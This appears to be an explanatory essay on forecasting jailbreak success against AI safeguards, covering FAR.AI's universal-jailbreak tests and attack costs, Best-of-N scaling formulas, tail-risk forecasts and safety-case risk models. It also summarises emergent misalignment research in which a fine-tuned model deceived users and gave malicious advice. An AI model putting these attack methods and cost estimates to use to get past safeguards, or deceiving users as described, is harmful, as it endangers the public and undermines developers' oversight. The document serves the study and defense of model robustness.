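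He also compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with strong records on general forecasting questions, using forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The forecasts were for 2024, so he had to judge them early, partly by comparing them with newer Metaculus forecasts. The experts looked better, although they were probably too certain that extreme results would not happen.

This reversed Steinhardt's impression from the year before, when he thought experts had underestimated progress even more than Hypermind's forecasters had. He suspected the difference was partly due to effort, because his earlier impression came from "informal hallway conversations", while the later forecasts were numbers that people had written down with some money at stake. He also thought that experts who choose to register forecasts may be better forecasters than those who don't. Most of the evidence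 about what safety researchers expected from attacks consists of remarks, and if Steinhardt is right, these may be a poor guide to the probabilities the same people would give if asked.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and its subjects included climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so this result is weak evidence about whether people who attack safeguards for a living would forecast attacks better than outsiders.

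### The survey on emergent misalignment

Owain Evans, who directs the research nonprofit TruthfulAI, and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. It deceived users, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said that the team had done "a little survey" asking people to predict the result, without telling them it had found anything surprising. The respondents did not expect the result. He also knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted it.

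Hindsight could not have changed these answers, so the survey is better evidence than the surprise researchers reported after the suffix attacks or the ten-example fine-tuning attack. However, Evans did not say how many people answered, who they were, when the survey took place, how the team worded the question or whether anyone gave probabilities. If the survey listed ten possible results, a respondent who gave the actual result a 10% chance did not expect it but may not have been overconfident.

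The main problem is that the respondents were all predicting the same event. Even a survey of a thousand people about one experiment can show only that a belief was widespread, not how often beliefs of that kind are wrong. The researchers who wrote the survey also already knew the result. People have more reason to run a survey like this when they have found something strange, so the surveys that exist will tend to make researchers look easy to surprise.

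The correct prediction also depended on the questions, the model and the training examples. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of one set of questions that the researchers had selected, but to fewer than 6% of those they had fixed in advance. Someone who predicted that the model would usually behave normally would therefore have been right about most of its answers, but would not have foreseen the misaligned ones, which were the discovery. Evans said that the flawed code had much less effect on weaker models, and that the effect on GPT-4o mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code, for instance to use in a security class.

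The survey tested whether people could foresee a side effect of fine-tuning. That is a different skill from predicting whether an attack will succeed, because no one in this experiment was trying to get past a safeguard. Respondents who knew the 2023 fine-tuning studies had good reason to expect weaker refusals, but refusing less often is different from volunteering malicious advice to someone who asked an innocent question.

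Evans now offers a partial explanation. Training on the flawed code changes the character of the assistant the model plays, and a generally malicious character may be easier to learn than one that is malicious about code and kind about everything else. But he adds that neural networks can also learn very narrow habits. A forecaster could have thought of both arguments before the experiment and had no good way to choose between them.

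### A red-teamer's choice of jailbreaks

FAR.AI's July 2026 tests include a prediction about the attacks themselves. Timm and colleagues built jailbreaks from 67 known techniques: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona for the model, 17 ways of disguising the text and 6 follow-up messages. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500 by hand.

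The red-teamer used techniques that had tended to work and left out those likely to do badly, in effect predicting that the 500 chosen combinations would beat random ones. The researchers spread both sets about evenly over the 23 core strategies, so the red-teamer could not succeed just by repeating a favourite strategy.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen combinations |
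|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Each technique appears in only some of the random combinations, so the researchers also checked each technique by comparing the success rates of combinations with and without it. They show five techniques that the red-teamer used far more often than chance, all of which raised the success rate, and five that the red-teamer left out, which made almost no difference or lowered it.

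The percentages in the table are shares of combinations, not of messages sent to the model. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three rounds, separately for each model and each of the five domains:

- In the first round, a combination had to work on at least 4 of 8 harmful requests.
- In the second, it had to work on at least 12 of 24 new requests.
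- In the last, it had to work on at least 54 of the domain's full set of 72.

The early rounds probably discarded few real universal jailbreaks. If a combination works on 75% of requests and each result is independent, it would pass the first round about 97% of the time and the second more than 99% of the time. In the first round, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a medium reasoning setting, while the other two models used a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting should not have helped Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

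Grading errors could matter more. People checked 600 answers and found that the automated graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. At those rates, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would be recorded as working on about 69% and fail the last round. The graders probably missed a smaller share of harmful answers from strong jailbreaks, because 385 combinations still passed on Grok 4.5, but the counts are more likely to be too low than too high. Random and chosen combinations went through the same rounds and graders, so these errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference between them.

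The red-teamer clearly knew which attacks were more likely to work. That is discrimination, and it does not show calibration, because the report gives no probabilities that the red-teamer recorded in advance. Suppose the red-teamer had given each of the 500 combinations the same chance of being a universal jailbreak. The Brier scores would have been:

| Probability given to every chosen combination | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |
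|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

A red-teamer with any of these beliefs could have chosen the same 500 combinations. To score well on all four models, a red-teamer would have needed to know how strong each model's safeguards were, which is a separate skill from knowing which techniques are best. Across the four models, 616 of the 2,000 tests of chosen combinations found a universal jailbreak, so someone who predicted a 31% chance of success every time would have been calibrated overall without knowing that two of the models would resist everything.

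The choice of techniques drew on experience of what had worked before, so it was not a completely blind prediction. FAR.AI had also run pilot tests on some of the models, and had tested an earlier version of Grok about two weeks before Grok 4.5. Experts should use such experience when they forecast, but it means the result may not carry over to an unfamiliar kind of safeguard. One red-teamer's success also can't show how well red-teamers in general would do.

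In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that as a machine-learning researcher he was surprised that many of the best techniques "aren't technical at all", and he compared them to tricking a gullible person. A researcher who expected mathematical search to produce the best attacks might therefore have ranked these techniques lower than the red-teamer did.

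A forecaster who knew how weak a model was overall could still have been wrong about particular domains. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 with either method, but found many in the other four domains. Ten of the combinations they chose had worked for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker. Gleave suggested that developers had started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that dangerous questions are easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry.

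Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could still have many universal jailbreaks, even though random testing found none. Finding none in 1,000 random combinations gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the share that are universal jailbreaks, or up to 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations. The true number may be zero, but showing that this is likely would require randomly testing far more than 1,000 combinations.

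### What the cost estimates predict

FAR.AI's headline costs of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are averages over the random search. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one universal jailbreak in a given domain. In simplified form:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful combinations are all different, and higher if they are minor variations on one idea. Such variations make the search harder because an attacker who doesn't think of the idea won't find any of them.

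The number of attempts per combination depends on how the attacker searches. In the researchers' model, confirming that a combination is universal takes 103 attempts, and a careless attacker makes all 103 on every combination. A careful attacker first tries each combination 8 times and continues only if at least half succeed. If 10% of combinations pass, the careful attacker averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination.

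| Domain | Grok 4.5, careful | Grok 4.5, careless | Gemini 3.1 Pro, careful | Gemini 3.1 Pro, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Skipping the quick check makes the search about 5 to 11 times as expensive. But Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain where the random search found universal jailbreaks for both, and this stayed true when the researchers changed their other assumptions. The estimates are therefore a much better guide to which model is cheaper to break than to what a particular attacker will spend.

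The $14,200 figure appears wherever the random search found nothing, including all five domains for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it cannot show which of those two models is stronger. It is better understood as a lower bound on the average cost to attackers. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least that an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. But if 0.3% of combinations worked, attackers would need to try about 333 on average, and about a quarter of them would succeed within the first 100, for less than a third of the average cost.

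All of these estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random through fixed combinations. Timm and colleagues say that attacks that adapt to the model's replies can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Results for GPT-5.5 suggest that the method of attack could matter a lot. FAR.AI's random and chosen combinations produced no universal jailbreak in the week of 29 June, but the UK AI Security Institute had found one within six hours in April. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards in between, and the two teams used different tests. Even so, $14,200 is not a reliable estimate of the cost of defeating a model's safeguards by the best available method.

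### The probabilities FAR.AI published in 2023

FAR.AI had earlier published explicit probabilities about adversarial robustness as a whole. Its March 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, considers whether anyone will solve the problem before or after transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society) arrives. The essay counts the problem as solved if no one can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remain, such as an attacker tricking a system into giving up 10% more in a trade.

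The last column below gives the score that each outcome would produce on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

| When robustness is solved | Probability | Brier score if this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | 0.965 |
| After transformative AI | 45% | 0.465 |
| Never | 35% | 0.665 |

A forecast that gave each outcome a one-third chance would score 0.667 whatever happened. FAR.AI's forecast would do clearly better than that only if the solution comes after transformative AI, and would do much worse if it comes before.

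The essay's low figure for an early solution is based on a decade of limited progress with image classifiers and on FAR.AI's attack on KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. The researchers chose Go because they expected such programs to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. This was evidence against the hope that AI systems would become robust once they were good enough at their task.

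The case for a later solution is that companies and governments will spend far more on the problem once much of the economy depends on AI, and that AI will do some of the research. The essay's precedent is cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades before defenders produced some that held. But better AI also helps attackers, so the balance between attack and defense might never change. That possibility is the main reason for the 35%.

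None of the three probabilities can be scored yet. People disagree about when AI becomes transformative, and waiting can't confirm that a problem will never be solved. A researcher might also argue that a system is safe because nobody dares to attack it, and it is unclear whether that would count as a solution under the definition.

The essay also contains a claim about AI systems of its time, which is easier to check. Its best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every AI system then in use for a non-trivial task. The suffix attacks that succeeded four months later support this claim, but it was not a bold prediction because the essay already cited successful attacks on language models.

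Gleave has since become more optimistic about one area of defense. In the 2026 interview, he said he had been "very skeptical" for much of his career that anyone would solve adversarial robustness, but now thought defenders had the advantage in stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over several turns. An attacker seeking such help has to keep the model cooperating through thousands of words without any monitor noticing, which is much harder than making a classifier mislabel one image. He was still pessimistic about requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, and said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

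The 2023 probabilities covered every way of exploiting AI to cause a catastrophe, and his new view covers only one, so his change of mind does not show that the probabilities were wrong. A number is also more precise than a description such as "very skeptical", which could mean a 5% chance of success or a 40% chance. The essay gave a 20% chance of a solution before transformative AI and a 65% chance of a solution eventually, so even the organisation that Gleave led thought in 2023 that the problem would probably be solved one day.

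## Statistical forecasts of attack success

The forecasts discussed so far came from human judgment, but researchers can also test an attack on a small scale, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to more attempts, more users or more capable models. They usually check the curve against larger tests they have already run, whose results were held back from the fit. Hindsight can therefore affect which formula they choose for the curve, though not the forecast once the formula is fixed.

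### More attempts at the same request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested the Best-of-N attack, which repeatedly tries small random variations of a request. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of 159 requests within 100 attempts per request, and on 78% within 10,000.

They found that success rates roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

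ASR is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Fitting the curve to the two Claude figures gives b a value of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9. On this curve, the success rate at 1,000 attempts would be about 62%.

To test the formula, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final success rate, after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. People reviewed the answers that the automated judge flagged, so false alarms are less of a concern here than in most studies of this attack. However, the forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, the ones a developer would most want to know about.

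The shape of the curve depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability θ, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)^N. When θ is 1 in 300, 100 attempts will probably all fail, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 96%. A naive forecaster who sees 100 failed attempts and sets θ to zero will predict that no attempt will ever succeed.

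In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) also criticise fitting a power law directly to the overall success rate. The points on the curve come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and the true power law may appear only after more attempts than the test included. They instead estimate how θ varies between requests, using a flexible family of curves called the Beta distribution. They recommend using more of the test attempts on the hardest requests, because these determine the success rate after many attempts.

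Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same distribution in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Their main formula extends the success rate after n attempts to a larger number, N:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

The constant α is smaller when more of the requests are very hard. If attacks succeed on 70% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1^0.4, or about 88%.

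The researchers tested how well results from 100 attempts could forecast attack success over 1,000 attempts, using 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two automated judges. The table shows four of these combinations, all with the same judge.

| Attack and target | Actual success at 1,000 | Naive forecast | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained suffix generator, GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
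| Random text changes, GPT-4.1 mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random text changes, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting by a trained model, Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

The 12 Beta forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the naive forecasts. Nine of the Beta forecasts were still too low, making the models look slightly safer than they were. The Beta forecasts predict how many requests the judge will count as broken, which may be more than the number that really are.

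The table also shows why a single attempt is a poor basis for comparing attacks. Feng and colleagues found that, on GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes worked less often than the suffix generator on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no fixed power law describes Best-of-N. In tests with up to 10,000 attempts per request on two small Qwen models, the exponent kept rising, so estimating it from a short test overstates how many requests will remain unbroken in a long one. Biroli's alternative assumes fewer extremely resistant requests than the Beta distribution. From tests with up to 100 variations of each request, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken to within a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta forecast on the two models.

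Those figures relied on a lenient judge. When humans checked one model's answers, they found that only 14% of those the judge had flagged were harmful. Biroli's formula remained accurate with a stricter judge. Most of the tests added noise to the numbers the model computes from the text, which requires access to its weights. The results may therefore not apply to closed models.

The Beta distribution can also fail when an attacker combines methods. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that one combined attack succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests but only rarely for others. A single Beta distribution could not fit the resulting two peaks in success rates.

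### The worst case among many queries

Best-of-N forecasts cover a fixed list of requests, but a deployed model also receives queries that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict the most dangerous of many new queries from a small sample of the same kind. Their method works even if every test query fails, because some come closer to succeeding than others:

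1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. This can come from the model's own probabilities for a particular answer or from sampling many answers.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
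4. Among n queries, the highest score should be near the one that only one query in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a straight line on which one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. Between those points, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Because the line is straight, −log p falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

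| Number of queries | −log p | Forecast p for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models from 2024, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To forecast the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries. The method fits a line to the top ten scores, and they compared it with a simpler baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

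| What they forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method's forecasts for the worst query had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

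The very large errors are less worrying than they seem because most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful content. The average error in that test was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The tail method also erred on the side of caution, underestimating the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

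For each substance, a language model had written all the queries from the same kind of instruction, so the test queries closely resembled the later ones. Real users' queries vary more. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

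A test can miss an entire kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million is of a dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. Extrapolating a line fitted to results from the ordinary prompts gives no information about the dangerous ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst results follow the line, instead of changing the formula. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst attacks less likely to succeed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a related method, but it extrapolated much less far, using 30% of a set of queries to predict the other 70%.

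Developers can make the test queries more realistic by taking them from past users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes replaying the start of these conversations and sampling the new model's next reply. The developer can then forecast the rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the rate afterwards. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this simulation is imprecise for rare events, and the most severe failures are usually rare.

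### The gap between attacker and target

Forecasters can also extrapolate from existing models to future ones. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from the attacking models so that these would cooperate, then had language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings. The researchers tried four attack methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each, and kept the best method's result for each pair.

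The success rate depended on the difference in general ability between the two models, which the researchers measured with a multiple-choice exam called MMLU-Pro. Their median curve is

log(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73 · gap − 0.79

where, for an attacker that scores A on the exam and a target that scores T,

gap = log(A / (1 − A)) − log(T / (1 − T))

The gap is therefore a difference in log odds, not percentage points. It is −1 when the attacker scores 50% and the target scores 73%, and also when the attacker scores 77% and the target scores 90%.

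| Gap | Example of attacker and target scores | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 77% and 90% | 7% |
| 0 | 90% and 90% | 31% |
| 1 | 90% and 77% | 72% |

The best success rate against each target also fell as the target's exam score rose, following a curve of this shape. The curve explained 83% of the variation between targets after the researchers excluded four early Llama models, which were much harder to break than expected from their scores. A curve fitted only to Qwen 2.5 models closely matched the results for the leading closed models of the time.

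Panfilov and colleagues then represented a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 89.8%. The formula gives the following success rates for such a person:

| Target's exam score | Predicted human success rate |
|---|---|
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

Under one statistical forecast, human red-teaming becomes less effective as models surpass human ability. The forecast is based on multiple-choice exam scores and is very sensitive near the top of the scale, where three more points cut the predicted success rate from 11% to 2%. Exam scores are also a crude measure of human attackers' skill, since a person who is good at tricking models may be mediocre at multiple-choice questions.

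Results from 2026 partly support the forecast. FAR.AI's red-teamer easily found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the Grok 4.5 jailbreaks was universal for biology. The gap in general ability between the red-teamer and Grok 4.5 was the same in every domain, so it cannot explain why biology was the exception. Safeguards aimed specifically at biology are a better explanation.

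Human experts could also still succeed, as the UK AI Security Institute showed by quickly jailbreaking GPT-5.5. This does not refute the formula, which covers 25 attempts with existing methods, because the institute's experts could keep trying and invent new methods. A fair test would give people 25 attempts at the same 50 requests, on models without separate classifiers. The results so far support the prediction that some models would become much harder for people to break, but not the claim that general ability is the main reason.

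### Predicting a model's weakness from a few probes

Developers may also want a quick estimate for a new model without running thousands of attacks. In May 2026, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, proposed using the model's replies to a few attack prompts, or probes. They convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use these to find previously tested models that reply in a similar way. The forecast is a weighted average:

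forecast = w · (share of probes that succeeded) + (1 − w) · (prediction from similar models)

The weight w is chosen to work well on models with known results. It averaged 17% with one probe and 84% with 50, because the new model's own results become more reliable with more probes.

The researchers had results for 79 models on 2,622 probes. They repeatedly used 50 of the models to predict results for the other 29. With 50 probes, the method scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models. The score rises as the method finds more of the vulnerable models and falls with false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.25.

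With that many probes, however, data from the similar models added little. Compared with counting successful probes alone, using them reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points with five probes and just over 2 with ten, but by 0.3 or less with 50. The method is therefore most useful when a developer can run only a few probes. If a model's true success rate is 40%, an estimate based only on the count from five probes will be off by about 17 points on average.

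The main judge in these tests counted almost any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, a shortcut that also exaggerated many early jailbreak results. A language-model judge ranked the models similarly, so the method seems better suited to ranking models than to estimating how often they give answers that are both harmful and useful.

Helm and colleagues also tested 100 versions of one small Gemma model that differed only in their standing instructions. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80% across these versions. A forecast for a model may therefore be badly wrong for a product built on it with different instructions.

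### From red-teaming effort to deployment risk

A developer cannot estimate expected harm from a forecast of attack success alone. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a hypothetical developer could connect the two. Red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take. The developer also runs a separate test to estimate how much time account bans would add. The results are combined into a curve, E(r), which shows the extra time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards.

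The yearly risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts to cause large-scale harm each year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards change p(t) by making attackers slower. If someone makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, and the chance of success at the end is the same. The risk added by the model is R with the protected model minus R with no model at all.

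Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, and each attacker needs 150 requests, at five a day, for a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If 40% of attackers would persist that long, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8 a year. If red-teaming shows that safeguards add 60 days, and only 5% of attackers would persist for 90 days, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year. If attackers would have succeeded 0.05 times a year without AI, the protected model adds 0.05 successes a year.

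But if 10% of attackers would persist for 90 days, the protected model adds 0.15 successes a year, three times as many. The red-teaming result is the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from a guess about attackers' patience. Most of the other inputs also depend on judgment:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | red-teaming, with some expert adjustment for bans |
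| Chance of success with an unprotected model, and requests per day | expert estimates informed by tests of the model's abilities |
| Chance of success without AI | expert judgment |
| Number of attempts, attackers' patience and damage per success | expert judgment |

Clymer and colleagues call their forecast "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and suggest choosing cautious values. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think all can be made cautious. One assumption is that AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. The forecast is for a hypothetical developer, so it has no measured error.

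The safety case also allows for a sudden failure. In a simulation with example settings, a universal jailbreak removed all protection, and the risk passed the developer's limit three months later. A developer who could fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be in time. The developer has this long to respond because attackers in the simulation need a long time to do harm. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow if attackers needed only days.

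### New kinds of attack

All these methods extrapolate from attacks already tried, so none can predict a new kind of attack. Even combining two known attacks can make a forecast obsolete. When Hughes and colleagues added many-shot jailbreaking to Best-of-N, the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. A developer who had measured Best-of-N alone would have overestimated the number of attempts needed by a factor of more than 20.

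Attackers who learn from failures also violate the assumptions behind several formulas. Kazdan and colleagues assume that every attempt at a request has the same chance of success, which rules out attacks that adapt to earlier replies. Biroli also excludes such attacks, and Jones and colleagues did not test users who change their queries in response to the model. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attack methods shifted their curve and made it steeper, so a new method could make the old constants wrong even if both models stayed the same.

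The power law for many-shot jailbreaking had the same limitation, because developers could use it only after someone had thought of the attack. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues shows what might happen after a new jailbreak appears, but the developer has to choose the date it appears in the simulation.

Forecasts based on how often past defenses failed account for new attacks indirectly, because they count every failure regardless of cause. That is why the record of image defenses was a good guide to how the twelve language-model defenses would fare. But a failure rate cannot show which attack will work or how many attempts it will take.

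## Whether surprise is evidence of overconfidence, and what causes it

The record of past failures was a much better predictor of how later defenses would fare than the developers' own figures. At first sight, this seems to be strong evidence that the developers were overconfident. Attacks broke 30 of 32 image defenses in three bulk re-tests, and most or all of the twelve language-model defenses in another. Nearly all the errors made the defenses look stronger than they were.

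The failures also continued after clear warnings. In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* described most papers that propose defenses as "quickly shown to be incorrect". Carlini (2020) wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that many newly broken defenses had the best-known flaw, a hidden gradient. Their developers knew about this flaw and had argued at length that their defenses didn't have it.

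The direction of the errors is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because a stronger attack can only lower measured robust accuracy. The size of the errors is more informative. Croce and Hein's results suggest that a large minority of developers made serious errors, rather than that the whole field was overconfident.

### Overestimation and overprecision

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for several different mistakes. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three:

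- Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as expecting five correct answers on a quiz and getting three.
- Overprecision is being too sure that your estimate is accurate. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer to a factual question, fewer than half of the ranges do.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people.

A broken defense can show overestimation. If a developer believed that a defense had 80% robust accuracy and the true figure was 30%, the developer overestimated it by 50 percentage points. Showing overprecision, which means being too certain of an estimate, also requires a range or a probability from the developer, and papers on defenses rarely give one. A developer who thought the figure was probably 80% but wouldn't have been surprised by 20% made the same overestimate without being too certain.

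Asking each developer for the probability that a defense will survive would not fully separate overestimating the defense from being too certain, because a developer who is too sure of success on a yes-or-no question makes both mistakes. Moore and Healy criticize most earlier research on overestimation for this reason, since it asked people how sure they were of single answers.

They also show that people can overestimate their performance on hard tasks without any bias in their reasoning. In their model, people combine what they expected beforehand with an imperfect impression of how they did:

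estimate = w · (prior expectation) + (1 − w) · (impression)

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose a developer expects defenses of a certain type to reach 50% robust accuracy, but the true figure for this defense is 20%. If the developer's own tests also suggest 20%, and w is 0.4, the estimate is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32%. The estimate is 12 points too high even though the developer reasoned correctly, because the problem was harder than expected.

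This could excuse some early mistakes, but it is a poor excuse for later ones, because researchers who had seen most defenses fail should have lowered their prior expectation that a new one would hold. The model also assumes that impressions are right on average, but a developer's own attacks almost always make a defense look stronger than it is.

The developers who denied hiding the gradient may have shown overplacement, an exaggerated belief that one is better than others, since they knew others had made this mistake but believed they had avoided it. Moore and Healy found that people usually rate themselves below others on hard tasks. The developers may differ because researchers who doubt they can do better than their predecessors don't publish defenses.

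### How attackers' choices affect the failure rate

Attackers have limited time, so they may prefer defenses that they expect to break. Suppose that 50 of 100 published defenses are breakable, and attackers can tell which with 90% accuracy. They pick out 45 of the breakable defenses and wrongly pick 5 of the sound ones. If they re-test only those 50, 90% of the re-tests succeed, although only half of all the defenses are breakable.

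In general, if a share b of defenses is breakable and attackers judge with accuracy a, the share of re-tests that succeed is

ba / (ba + (1 − b)(1 − a))

| Share of all defenses that are breakable | Share of re-tests that succeed when a = 90% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% |

If attackers could tell which defenses were breakable with 90% accuracy, which is plausible for an expert, only about 63% of all defenses would need to be breakable to produce the 30 successes in 32 re-tests of image defenses. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini described attacking a new image defense by asking which familiar pattern of failure it fits. He also thought his papers had probably broken more image defenses than everyone else's combined, so the record depends heavily on what one person finds worth attacking.

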